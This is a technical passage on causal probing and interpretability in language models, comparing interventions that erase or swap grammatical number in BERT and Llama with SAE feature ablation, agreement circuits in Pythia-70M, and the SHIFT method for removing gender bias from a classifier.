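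Editing only the subject in layer 8 lowered accuracy to 57.5%. An average near 50% can result from erasing number, but also from a mixture of sentences where the edit reversed the model's answer and sentences where it had no effect. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows the subject's number, and editing the subject in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy on such sentences close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows the number, and editing the subject had no effect.

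In layers 10 to 12, neither edit worked at first. Hao and Linzen had trained the probes on activations at the subject, so they trained new ones at the position of the main verb. Editing along the new directions in layer 12 lowered accuracy to 7.6%. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that BERT doesn't use a linear encoding of number in its upper layers. They accept that their method can never prove that a model doesn't use such an encoding.

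A negative result is somewhat stronger when both edits fail, though this problem remains. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied how models represent the removal of an object from a box. Erasing a "removed" signal at the object's token changed the model's behaviour as expected, but neither erasing nor reversing the signal at the box's token did.

Hao and Linzen also checked for side effects by editing the representations of words other than nouns and verbs. This had no effect on how well BERT predicted those words, while the same edit along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8 on average. The comparison may favor the number directions, because the representations of words without grammatical number may have only small components along them. In that case, the edit would barely change those representations.

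### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

These experiments judge an edit by its effect on the verb, which depends on both how well the edit worked and how much BERT relies on number. Canby and colleagues measured the first separately. From a collection of more than a million Wikipedia sentences, they kept those where BERT's vocabulary contained both forms of the verb. The edits targeted the subject's number and were meant to leave alone the number of any noun between the subject and the verb, such as "keys" in "the girl with the keys". About 83% of the sentences had no such noun and could only be used for the subject's number.

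To read both properties after an edit, they trained validation probes, which are classifiers not used to make the edit. They used 40% of the sentences to train these probes, another 40% to fit the edits and the remaining 20%, about 305,000 sentences, for the test. The probes were nonlinear networks with one to three hidden layers. On unedited activations in the last layer, the probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%.

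Let $P$ be a validation probe's probabilities before the edit and $\hat{P}$ its probabilities afterwards. The distance between two sets of probabilities is the total variation distance,

$$\delta(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z |p(z) - q(z)|.$$

A perfect swap to the value $z'$ should make the probe certain of $z'$. Intervention completeness for a swap is therefore one minus the distance from that certainty, which is simply the probability that the probe now gives to $z'$:

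$$C_{\text{swap}} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P},\, \mathbf{1}_{z'}) = \hat{P}(z').$$

A perfect erasure should leave the probe with equal probabilities for all $k$ values, written $U$. The distance from $U$ can be at most $(k-1)/k$, so the formula rescales it:

$$C_{\text{erase}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P},\, U).$$

Intervention selectivity uses the probe for the other noun, and measures how little its probabilities change:

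$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}, P)}{m}, \qquad m = \max\left(1 - \min_z P(z),\ \max_z P(z)\right).$$

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores,

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

It is low whenever either score is low. Selectivity here covers only one other property, so an edit with a high score may still have damaged something else.

### Swaps score higher than erasures

Canby and colleagues compared AlterRep with INLP, R-LACE and three gradient-based swaps. The simplest swap, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), comes from research on fooling classifiers. It moves every coordinate of the activation by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction pushes a nonlinear probe towards predicting the other grammatical number. PGD takes many smaller steps of this kind, and AutoAttack combines several such methods. The table shows the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method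 at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

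AlterRep and INLP are the most informative pair to compare because they use the same classifiers. INLP was slightly more selective, so its lower reliability comes entirely from its low completeness. The gradient methods, by contrast, changed the subject's number fairly well but also disturbed the other noun's number, perhaps because they move all 768 coordinates.

The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while INLP and R-LACE came last in nearly every layer. PGD and FGSM reached the highest reliability overall, in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode these properties nonlinearly in its earlier layers and more linearly in its later layers, where a linear edit would be enough and a more powerful one would mostly add damage.

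BERT's own output supports the scores for AlterRep. At most strengths, AlterRep lowered BERT's accuracy on verb agreement from 98.6% to nearly zero. The gradient methods matched this drop only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they were less selective. So in the last layer, the swap changed both the validation probes' predictions and BERT's choice of verbs.

### A subject with no number

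Canby and colleagues attribute the low scores for erasure to the lack of any real sentence that an erased activation should resemble. Changing the number of "boy" in "The boy with the keys" should give an activation like the one for "The boys with the keys". No sentence shows what the activation should be after the number is erased, because English has no form of "boy" that is neither singular nor plural. They argue that any erasure method will have this problem, however well it chooses its directions.

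In the two-dimensional example, suppose the experimenter knows the direction $v_1 = (1, 0)$ along which number enters the activation. Swapping the number of the plural subject at $(1.6, 0.8)$ gives $(-0.4, 0.8)$, the activation of a singular subject with the same $s$. Erasing it gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is halfway between the plural and singular activations and which no input produces. Even a complete and selective erasure can therefore violate the third assumption of the removal inference, that the rest of the model can process the edited activation normally.

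*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) generalizes this halfway point. It proves that if an edit erases a property completely and keeps all other information, an activation and its swapped counterparts all map to the same erased point. The result assumes that a classifier can read the property from the original activation without error. The erased point then represents the whole set of counterparts, but the proof does not require a model to produce it on any real input.

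The argument is a little too strong as a claim about English, though. "The sheep in the field" leaves the number of its subject open, so a model has to give some probability to both "is" and "are". Activations that don't specify number therefore occur naturally at the position of the verb, though rarely. An erased activation for "The boy with the keys" still contains everything else about the boy, and an experiment could check whether it resembles these naturally ambiguous activations.

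### What the validation probes had never seen

Erased activations match no input, which also casts doubt on the completeness scores. Canby and colleagues trained their validation probes only on natural activations. A successful swap produces activations close to that training data, but an erasure does not. As Canby and colleagues note, the probes' outputs after an erasure may therefore mean little.

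The formula makes the problem worse because, for a property with two values, completeness depends only on how confident the probe is, not on whether its answer is right. Suppose an eraser moved every activation to a single point. Nothing could then recover the subject's number, but the probe would still output probabilities at that point. If it gave 0.9 to singular and 0.1 to plural, completeness would be only $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. INLP's score of 0.33 means the probe gave an average probability of about 0.83 to whichever number it rated more likely. The score doesn't measure how often that was the subject's original number.

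Canby and colleagues defend equal probabilities as the target on the grounds that BERT is frozen too. BERT cannot adapt to erased activations, so they argue that a probe standing in for it should not be trained to do so either. This is a good reason not to retrain the probe if the question is what BERT itself can still use. But it assumes that unfamiliar activations affect the probe and BERT in the same way, which may not be true of networks trained for different tasks.

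When Lasri and colleagues removed 33 directions from BERT's last layer, accuracy fell by 23 points, most of the way to what BERT would score by always guessing the more common grammatical number. Canby and colleagues removed up to 40 dimensions from the same layer and never obtained high completeness. The comparison is rough because the two experiments selected their sentences differently, but BERT seems to have lost more of the information about number than the completeness scores indicate.

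Some of the incompleteness is probably real. INLP and R-LACE received higher completeness scores from linear validation probes than from nonlinear ones, which would be consistent with their leaving behind information that only a nonlinear classifier can detect. A linear probe may also be less confident about activations near its boundary. The methods ranked the same with either kind of probe. To test whether information remains after an erasure, an experimenter could check whether the probe's confident answers match the original grammatical number. If they matched no more often than chance, the erasure would have worked and the completeness score would be wrong.

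Even that outcome would not fully justify erasure. The objection is that a network trained on natural activations is unreliable on erased ones, and this also applies to BERT's later layers. If INLP's low completeness is a measurement error, the error is itself a sign that erased activations are unusual. Swapped activations may also be unnatural, as the errors at $\alpha = 8$ suggest, and later work has measured how far other edited activations diverge from natural ones.

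### Swapping number in Llama-3-8B

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three scores to two next-token models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. It introduces a swap called HDMI that needs no probe. If the model scores "is" above "are" and the experimenter wants the reverse, HDMI changes the activation to raise the score of "are" relative to "is". In the last layer, this means moving the activation along $u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}$, where $u_w$ is the vector whose dot product with the activation gives the score of word $w$.

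The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Wikipedia sentences were:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

AlterRep's high completeness and its lead over the gradient methods therefore carry over to a larger and more recent kind of model. But Khorasani and colleagues tested no erasure method, so their results don't show whether swaps are still more complete than erasures in Llama.

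AlterRep did worse in Pythia-70M. On the Wikipedia sentences its completeness was almost perfect, but its selectivity was only 0.32, so its reliability was 0.49, against 0.61 for FGSM. On a separate set of constructed sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, its completeness was 0.95 in Llama and 0.50 in Pythia. Swapping number, like erasing it, depends on finding good directions. Khorasani and colleagues report that on some tasks the probes used to make the edits in Pythia were only about 70% accurate, which made the methods that depend on them unstable.

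HDMI avoids that dependence, but it is less suitable for testing whether a model uses number. It takes its direction from the output weights for the two verbs, so a large enough step in the last layer will make the other verb the more probable of the two, whether or not the model normally uses the subject's number to choose a verb. AlterRep takes its direction from a probe for number, so the model's verb could have stayed the same.

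## Ablating features in a subject-verb agreement circuit

Researchers who erased or swapped grammatical number in BERT first trained classifiers on words labelled singular or plural. Marks and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement using directions that SAEs had learned without labels, and used pairs of sentences only to choose which features to ablate. Ablating a feature subtracts only that feature's contribution to the activation, whereas INLP removes everything along a direction.

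### What ablating a feature removes

To ablate feature $j$, Tiwari and colleagues subtract its amount $f_j(x)$ times its direction $v_j$:

$$\tilde{x} = x - f_j(x)\,v_j.$$

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reaches the same result by encoding the activation as feature amounts, setting the chosen amount to zero, decoding the rest, and adding back the original SAE error. Leaving out the last step removes the error along with the feature, because the model then runs on the edited reconstruction alone.

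Dropping the SAE's reconstruction error can do a lot of damage by itself. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. The SAEs explained between 85% and 96% of its variance, depending on the layer, but replacing one layer's activations with their reconstructions still raised the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, even with no features ablated. An experiment that drops the error therefore has to compare the ablated reconstruction with the unedited one, because a comparison with the original model would also include the loss from dropping the error.

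Even with the error kept, ablating a feature doesn't remove everything along its direction. Suppose two features have unit directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ with $v_1 \cdot v_2 = 0.5$, and let $x = 3v_1 + 2v_2$.

| Edit | Result | Reading along $v_1$ | Reading along $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3v_1 + 2v_2$ | 4 | 3.5 |
| Ablate feature 1 | $2v_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| Project out $v_1$ | $-v_1 + 2v_2$ | 0 | 1.5 |

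The reading along $v_1$ starts at 4, of which feature 2 contributes $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Ablating feature 1 leaves that 1 in place. Projecting out $v_1$ removes the whole reading, but it leaves feature 1 with a coefficient of −1, and the SAE never outputs negative activations.

Whether the remaining 1 is informative depends on what feature 2 responds to. Suppose feature 1 is 3 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. If feature 2 doesn't depend on number, the singular version of the sentence has the activation $2v_2$, which is what the ablation produces. The ablation has then turned a plural subject into a singular one, much like the swaps in BERT. But if feature 2 also depends on number, and is 2 for plurals and 0 for singulars, a probe can still perfectly separate plurals, at $2v_2$, from singulars, at zero.

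INLP and LEACE would remove this second trace of grammatical number, because they use the labels to find whatever a linear classifier could still decode. Feature ablation doesn't include this check, so it isn't a form of concept erasure and doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone.

Ablating one of several features that jointly encode a direction can even add something new to the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a construction in which an SAE represents $x = a\,v$ with two features on either side of $v$:

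$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-),$$

where $u$ is at right angles to $v$. The reconstruction is perfect. Ablating $d_+$ leaves half of the original amount along $v$, together with $-\tfrac{a}{2}\tan\theta$ along $u$, a direction in which the original activation had no component. At $\theta = 80°$, the ablated activation is 2.9 times as long as the original, and the length has no upper limit as $\theta$ approaches 90°.

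The proof concerns TopK SAEs, which limit how many features can be active but not how large their activations are. Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the activations. At 80° that sum would be 5.8 times the activation of a single feature along $v$, so training should discourage such extreme cases.

### Scoring every feature

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on three activations in each layer of Pythia-70M: the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, the layer's block of neurons; and the residual stream. Each SAE had 32,768 features, 64 times the number of dimensions in its input activation. They then treated the model as a graph. A node is one feature or one SAE error at a particular token, so the same feature at two tokens counts as two nodes.

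They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject. There were four structures:

| Structure | Example | Correct and incorrect verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

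To measure a node's importance, they started from one sentence of the pair, the clean input, and gave the node the value it has on the other sentence, the patch input. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The node's indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

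where "do" means that the experimenter overwrites the node's value and lets the rest of the model run on. A large effect means that this one node can shift the choice between the two verbs by itself.

An exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for every node. Attribution patching avoids this by assuming that $m$ changes in a straight line:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

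Two forward runs provide the two values of every node, and one backward run provides all the gradients.

The straight-line assumption can fail badly. Suppose a later unit computes $\max(0, a - 1)$, and the node goes from $a = 0$ on the clean input to $a = 3$ on the patch input. The true effect on that unit is 2, but attribution patching estimates 0 because the gradient at $a = 0$ is zero.

Marks and colleagues chose integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over ten values between the two ends. In this example, seven of the ten lie above 1, where the gradient is 1, so the estimate is $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$. In Pythia-70M, attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did much better there.

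Attribution patching can fail almost completely in larger models. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared it with exact patching on sentences in which one person gives another an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, its correlation with exact patching was 0.006. The paper's own method, relevance patching (RelP), treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants during the backward run, and its correlation with exact patching was 0.956. The researchers also used RelP to find agreement circuits in Pythia-70M that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

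Marks and colleagues averaged each node's estimated effect over the sentence pairs and kept the nodes whose average exceeded a threshold in either direction. They chose the connections between nodes in a similar way. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit. The estimates are used only to select nodes, and the tests that follow use real ablations, so a bad estimate can produce a poor circuit but can't make that circuit pass the tests.

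The circuit found still depends on the search method. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* replaces the threshold with a learned mask that switches features on or off, and finds smaller circuits for agreement and other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks that two methods, RelP and a version of integrated gradients, found for the same task. On average, the two circuits shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either, while circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56%. Several different circuits for the same task may therefore pass every test.

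### Faithfulness and the complement test

To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues fixed every node outside it at its average value over the dataset and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. If $m(C)$ is the average preference in this condition, $m(M)$ the preference of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference when every node has its average value, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

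A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's full preference. For the complement test, they ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the score to 0. They call this property completeness, but it describes a circuit and is unrelated to intervention completeness.

Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to recover most of the model's preference. When Marks and colleagues built circuits from neurons instead, they needed about 1,500 to recover half. In the complement test, ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the verb, even with all SAE errors left in place. They had to ablate hundreds of neurons to get the same effect.

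Marks and colleagues then interpreted the circuit for agreement across a relative clause by hand, using a high threshold to reduce it to a manageable 86 nodes. In their interpretation, features at the subject detect its number, and the model uses this information in two pathways. One generally promotes verbs that match the subject. The other uses features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase to move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model needs it. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shared over 85% of its features with this one, so Pythia-70M seems to handle the two structures similarly.

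The 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21. This score measures the strength of the preference for the correct verb, not the share of sentences the circuit gets right. If the full model favours the correct verb by 20 to 1 and the fully ablated model has no preference, a circuit with a score of 0.21 favours it by about 1.9 to 1. Most of the preference depends on nodes outside the circuit.

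The result also seems to conflict with the claim that fewer than 100 nodes recover most of the behaviour. That claim is presumably about the average over the four structures, in which case agreement across a relative clause needs more nodes than the other structures do. Either way, the circuit that Marks and colleagues explained is less faithful than the circuits behind their headline result.

The labels in the diagram are uncertain too. Raters from an online community of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety scored how interpretable features and neurons were on a scale from 0 to 100. Features with large effects on agreement averaged 62.3, random features 52.8, and neurons with large effects on agreement 30.2. Marks and colleagues noticed that the raters often labelled a feature by topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns, which are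 what matter in an agreement circuit.

### What the SAE errors contribute

The circuits contain SAE errors as well as features. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream errors, the model performed much worse, and adding more features could not fully restore its performance. Removing the attention and MLP errors was less disruptive. One likely reason is that an attention or MLP output is a single addition to the residual stream, while the stream itself carries everything that earlier layers have computed.

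*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports a similar result for agreement across a relative clause in Gemma-2 2B, a much larger model. Ablating the residual-stream errors in the circuit destroyed the model's performance.

This could mean that the errors contain information about number that the SAEs failed to capture, or that the model cannot process activations without them. The indirect effects partly support the first explanation. Several error nodes passed the threshold for the 86-node circuit, so replacing an error alone with its value from the other sentence should change the preference between the verbs. The two sentences differ only in number, so those errors must contain some information about it. But the second explanation could still account for much of the damage, given how much the loss rises when a reconstruction replaces a single layer's activations.

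Counting nodes doesn't show how much the errors contribute, because a feature node is one number, while an error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers that nobody has interpreted. Marks and colleagues accept that this makes comparisons with neurons unfair, so they also report scores for circuits without error nodes. They noticed that with better SAEs, the errors accounted for a smaller share of the total effect.

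Leaving the errors in place causes the opposite problem, because information about the property can pass through them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablates features in Gemma-2 2B but fixes each layer's error at its value on the unedited input. On the test prompts, the errors account for 6% of the variance in the first layer and 53% in layer 22. An ablation in an early layer therefore cannot affect about half of what layer 22 contains. If the output stays the same after the ablation, the feature may still matter, since later errors may supply the same information. The complement test in Pythia-70M is more convincing on this point, because performance collapsed even though the errors remained.

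### Average values for everything else

The two tests ablate very different numbers of nodes. In layers 2 to 5 of Pythia-70M, the averages that Marks and colleagues report for each SAE add up to about 1,400 active features per token. A six-word opening such as "The athlete that the managers like" therefore activates roughly 8,500. The faithfulness test keeps fewer than 100 nodes and replaces the rest with average values. An intervention that large would be alarming in amnesic probing, where damage can be mistaken for evidence that the model uses a property. Here, damage lowers the faithfulness score, so it usually counts against the circuit.

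The information that survives ablation depends on the averages that replace the features' activations. Marks and colleagues computed these averages separately for each position in the sentence, using sentences with the same structure. The averages therefore preserve whatever these sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb should come next. A faithful circuit accounts for the choice between "do" and "does" within a given type of sentence, but it need not contain the features that identify that type.

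Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code with nearly all weights fixed at zero, and ablated nodes by setting them to their averages over the whole training distribution. Because these averages aren't specific to the task, a circuit has to supply the task's context as well. Their circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark still had only 12 nodes and 9 connections.

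Mean ablation also brings back the problem of a subject with no number. If a feature's activation is 3 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and both are equally common, mean ablation sets it to 1.5, a value that may not occur on any real sentence. Most SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so mean ablation also gives many of them a small activation on sentences where they should be at zero. Mean ablation of a whole component at least produces the average of real activations, but a circuit that keeps some features at their true values and sets thousands of others to their averages produces a mixture that probably never occurs when the model runs normally.

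Faithfulness scores vary with such choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 for identifying who receives an object. The scores were lower when the experimenters replaced the ablated parts' values with values from other sentences instead of averages. They also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the average, and changed when the experimenters ablated connections instead of whole components. A score of 0.8 or 0.21 therefore depends on both the circuit and how the rest of the model was ablated.

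Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, leaving the first two of Pythia-70M's six layers intact. Components in early layers mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit. For example, a feature that detects "managers" does not help with "secretaries". The choice is reasonable, but the scores therefore provide little evidence about how the model first detects a noun's number. They mainly measure how that information reaches the verb and affects the prediction.

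### The missing random sets

The complement test needs a control more than the faithfulness test does, because any damage the ablation does to the model's behaviour counts in the circuit's favour. Marks and colleagues compared features with neurons but reported no ablations of random feature sets of the same size. General damage is less of a worry here than when INLP deleted nearly all of BERT's dimensions, since ablating a few nodes was enough to remove the behaviour. But the chosen features might be among the most active ones, and ablating any equally active features might disturb the choice of verb.

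Later experiments have added such controls. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. This is a weak test if most connections in a model are irrelevant to the task. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* matches its random features to the chosen ones by how active they are. This addresses the objection that random directions in BERT removed much less of the activation than the targeted ones. On one task where the model must infer a rule from examples, ablating nine chosen features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine similarly active random features left it at 93.6% on average.

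A further control is to ablate the circuit for a different task, much as Lasri and colleagues applied the directions for verbs to nouns. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this with SAE features in Gemma-2 2B. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, ablating a task's own features removed 55% to 72% of the model's accuracy, while ablating another task's features removed 26% to 31%, so a substantial part of the damage was not specific to the task. Ablating the features for two-digit addition removed all of the model's accuracy on that task.

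The same experiment shows how averaging over examples can hide a feature's importance. For the task of naming the person who receives an object, ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's most important features greatly lowered the probability of the correct name. The recurring features apparently encoded the sentence template, while the features that identified the right person varied between examples. A circuit built from averages could therefore miss the features that determine the answer. Subject-verb agreement may be less vulnerable to this problem because the model only has to distinguish singular from plural.

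These controls suggest that feature ablations can be specific, but none of them was run on the Pythia-70M circuits, so they don't show whether the ablations in the original experiment were specific.

### Agreement in a few hundred neurons

The contrast with 1,500 neurons made SAE features look like a much better unit for describing circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced much of it to what the earlier comparison had counted as a neuron. In its simplest form, an MLP computes

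$$h = g(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\,h,$$

where $g$ applies the same nonlinear function to each entry of $h$ separately. Marks and colleagues had used coordinates of the output, each of which mixes contributions from all the entries of $h$. Arora and colleagues used the entries of $h$ itself. They argue that these are more natural units because $g$ acts on them one at a time, while nothing similar singles out the coordinates of the output.

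They repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four structures, using 300 sentence pairs to choose nodes and 40 others to test them. Circuits built from entries of $h$ were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits built from output coordinates. SAE features still did somewhat better than entries of $h$ when integrated gradients selected the nodes. With RelP, the two did about equally well, and about 200 neurons scored close to 1 for faithfulness and close to 0 on the complement test. Comparing the units on Gemma-2 2B and 9B gave similar results.

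The 200 neurons in Llama and the 1,500 in Pythia-70M come from different models and different sets of components, so the comparison within Llama is more informative. That comparison removes one argument for using SAE features in circuits, though people may still find features easier to interpret. Neurons also have a practical advantage in ablation experiments because together they make up the MLP's activation exactly, leaving no SAE error.

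Circuits made only of MLP neurons leave out attention, which has to carry the subject's number to the verb. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) included attention and found that 18 neurons and a single attention head in Pythia-1B carried most of the agreement signal in sentences that begin like "The key to the cabinet". The circuit also worked on relative clauses and on sentences from Wikipedia.

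They measured the model's preference for the correct verb as a log-probability difference $G$, and tested a circuit $C$ in two ways:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}.$$

Here $G^b$ is the preference on the original sentence, and $G^s$ is the preference for the same verb after changing the subject's number. The necessity test replaces the circuit's values with averages. The sufficiency test replaces them with their values from the changed sentence. A sufficiency score of 1 means this replacement shifts the preference as much as changing the subject's number does.

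Yao and colleagues preferred this second test to faithfulness because it is hard to decide what lies outside a circuit, especially when the circuit is a single component. As with the swaps in BERT, the predicted result is a reversed answer. Every inserted value comes from a real sentence, but there may be no sentence that produces those values together with the ones left unchanged.

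## Removing gender from a classifier by ablating chosen features

The agreement circuits explain a choice that a model makes correctly, but Marks and colleagues also used feature ablation to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong property. Their method, Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), needs no labels for the unwanted property, because a person looks at what activates each feature and decides which ones to remove.

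### Choosing the features

SHIFT requires a language model, a classifier trained on its activations, and SAEs for the layers that feed the classifier. It has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data. The search is the one behind the agreement circuits, except that the texts don't come in pairs, so a feature's effect is the change in the loss when its amount goes to zero.
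2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero on every input.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with the ablations in place.

Marks and colleagues tested this on the biographies dataset, reduced to two professions. The training set holds only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the label perfectly, and the labels don't determine whether the classifier learns gender or profession. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier is a logistic regression on the residual stream after the fifth of Pythia-70M's six layers, averaged over the tokens of a biography.

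Marks and colleagues found 67 features in their search and judged 55 of them irrelevant. For example, they ablated a feature that responds to female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words like "husband" and "née", but kept one that responds to nursing terms such as "RN". In Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant.

### Accuracy on the balanced biographies

In the table below, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. The worst group is the one with the lowest profession accuracy of the four.

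| Method | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
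| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Keyword baseline | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data. The two skylines use the balanced labels to pick the features or neurons that contribute most to gender accuracy, then ablate as many as SHIFT does.

Since the four groups are equally large, the profession and gender figures together also give the accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and on people who don't. Let $c$ be the profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $i$ the profession accuracy on female professors and male nurses. In the second pair, every correct answer about profession counts as a wrong answer about gender, so

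$$\text{profession} = \frac{c + i}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{c + (1 - i)}{2}.$$

For Pythia, this gives $c = 99.3\%$ and $i = 24.5\%$ before the edit. After SHIFT, the figures are 92.5% and 84.5%, and after retraining they are 95.1% and 91.1%. The ablation therefore lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the people the classifier had been getting right and raised it by 60 on the others.

SHIFT did more harm in Gemma, where accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.6% to 77.5%, but retraining the classifier brought it back to 97.4%. Retraining cannot recover information that the ablation destroyed, so most of the loss must have come from a mismatch between the old classifier and the edited activations, as in the LEACE experiment on the same biographies.

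Retraining is also a demanding test of the ablation, because gender still predicts every label in the training data. If the ablation had left gender as easy to read as before, the new classifier would probably have relied on it again.

Ablating random features had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because a random set probably consists largely of features that are inactive on the biographies. Marks and colleagues found that in every Pythia SAE, fewer than half of the features were active even once in a test batch. The feature skyline is a more informative comparison. In Pythia, SHIFT matched the skyline's profession accuracy and did better on the worst group, without using any gender labels. In Gemma, the skyline did somewhat better than SHIFT.

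The neuron skyline did much worse because the neurons that matter most for gender also help predict profession. Arora and colleagues' objection about agreement circuits applies here too, since many of these "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output.

The keyword baseline describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 words about the two jobs, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It needs no SAE, and in Gemma it beat SHIFT until the classifier was retrained. Ablating the whole circuit in Gemma and then retraining would also be a useful comparison, since the human judge exempted only three features from ablation.

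### Whether gender is gone

The results are good evidence that the classifier used gender through the ablated features as a group. They are much weaker evidence about any single feature, because a few wrong labels among the 55 might make little difference to the total effect. Raters found the features in this circuit easy to interpret, scoring them 81.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 62.3 for the agreement features. But a feature that is easy to label can also respond to other things.

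The results also don't show that the activations no longer contain gender. The 52% gender accuracy measures how often the profession classifier's answers match gender, and a probe trained to detect gender might still succeed. Some of the relevant information may also be in the SAE errors, which SHIFT leaves in place. When *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with SAEs specialised for rare concepts, the circuit grew from 602 to 908 features at the same threshold, and the extra features captured some of what had been in the errors. Profession accuracy rose by 1.7%.

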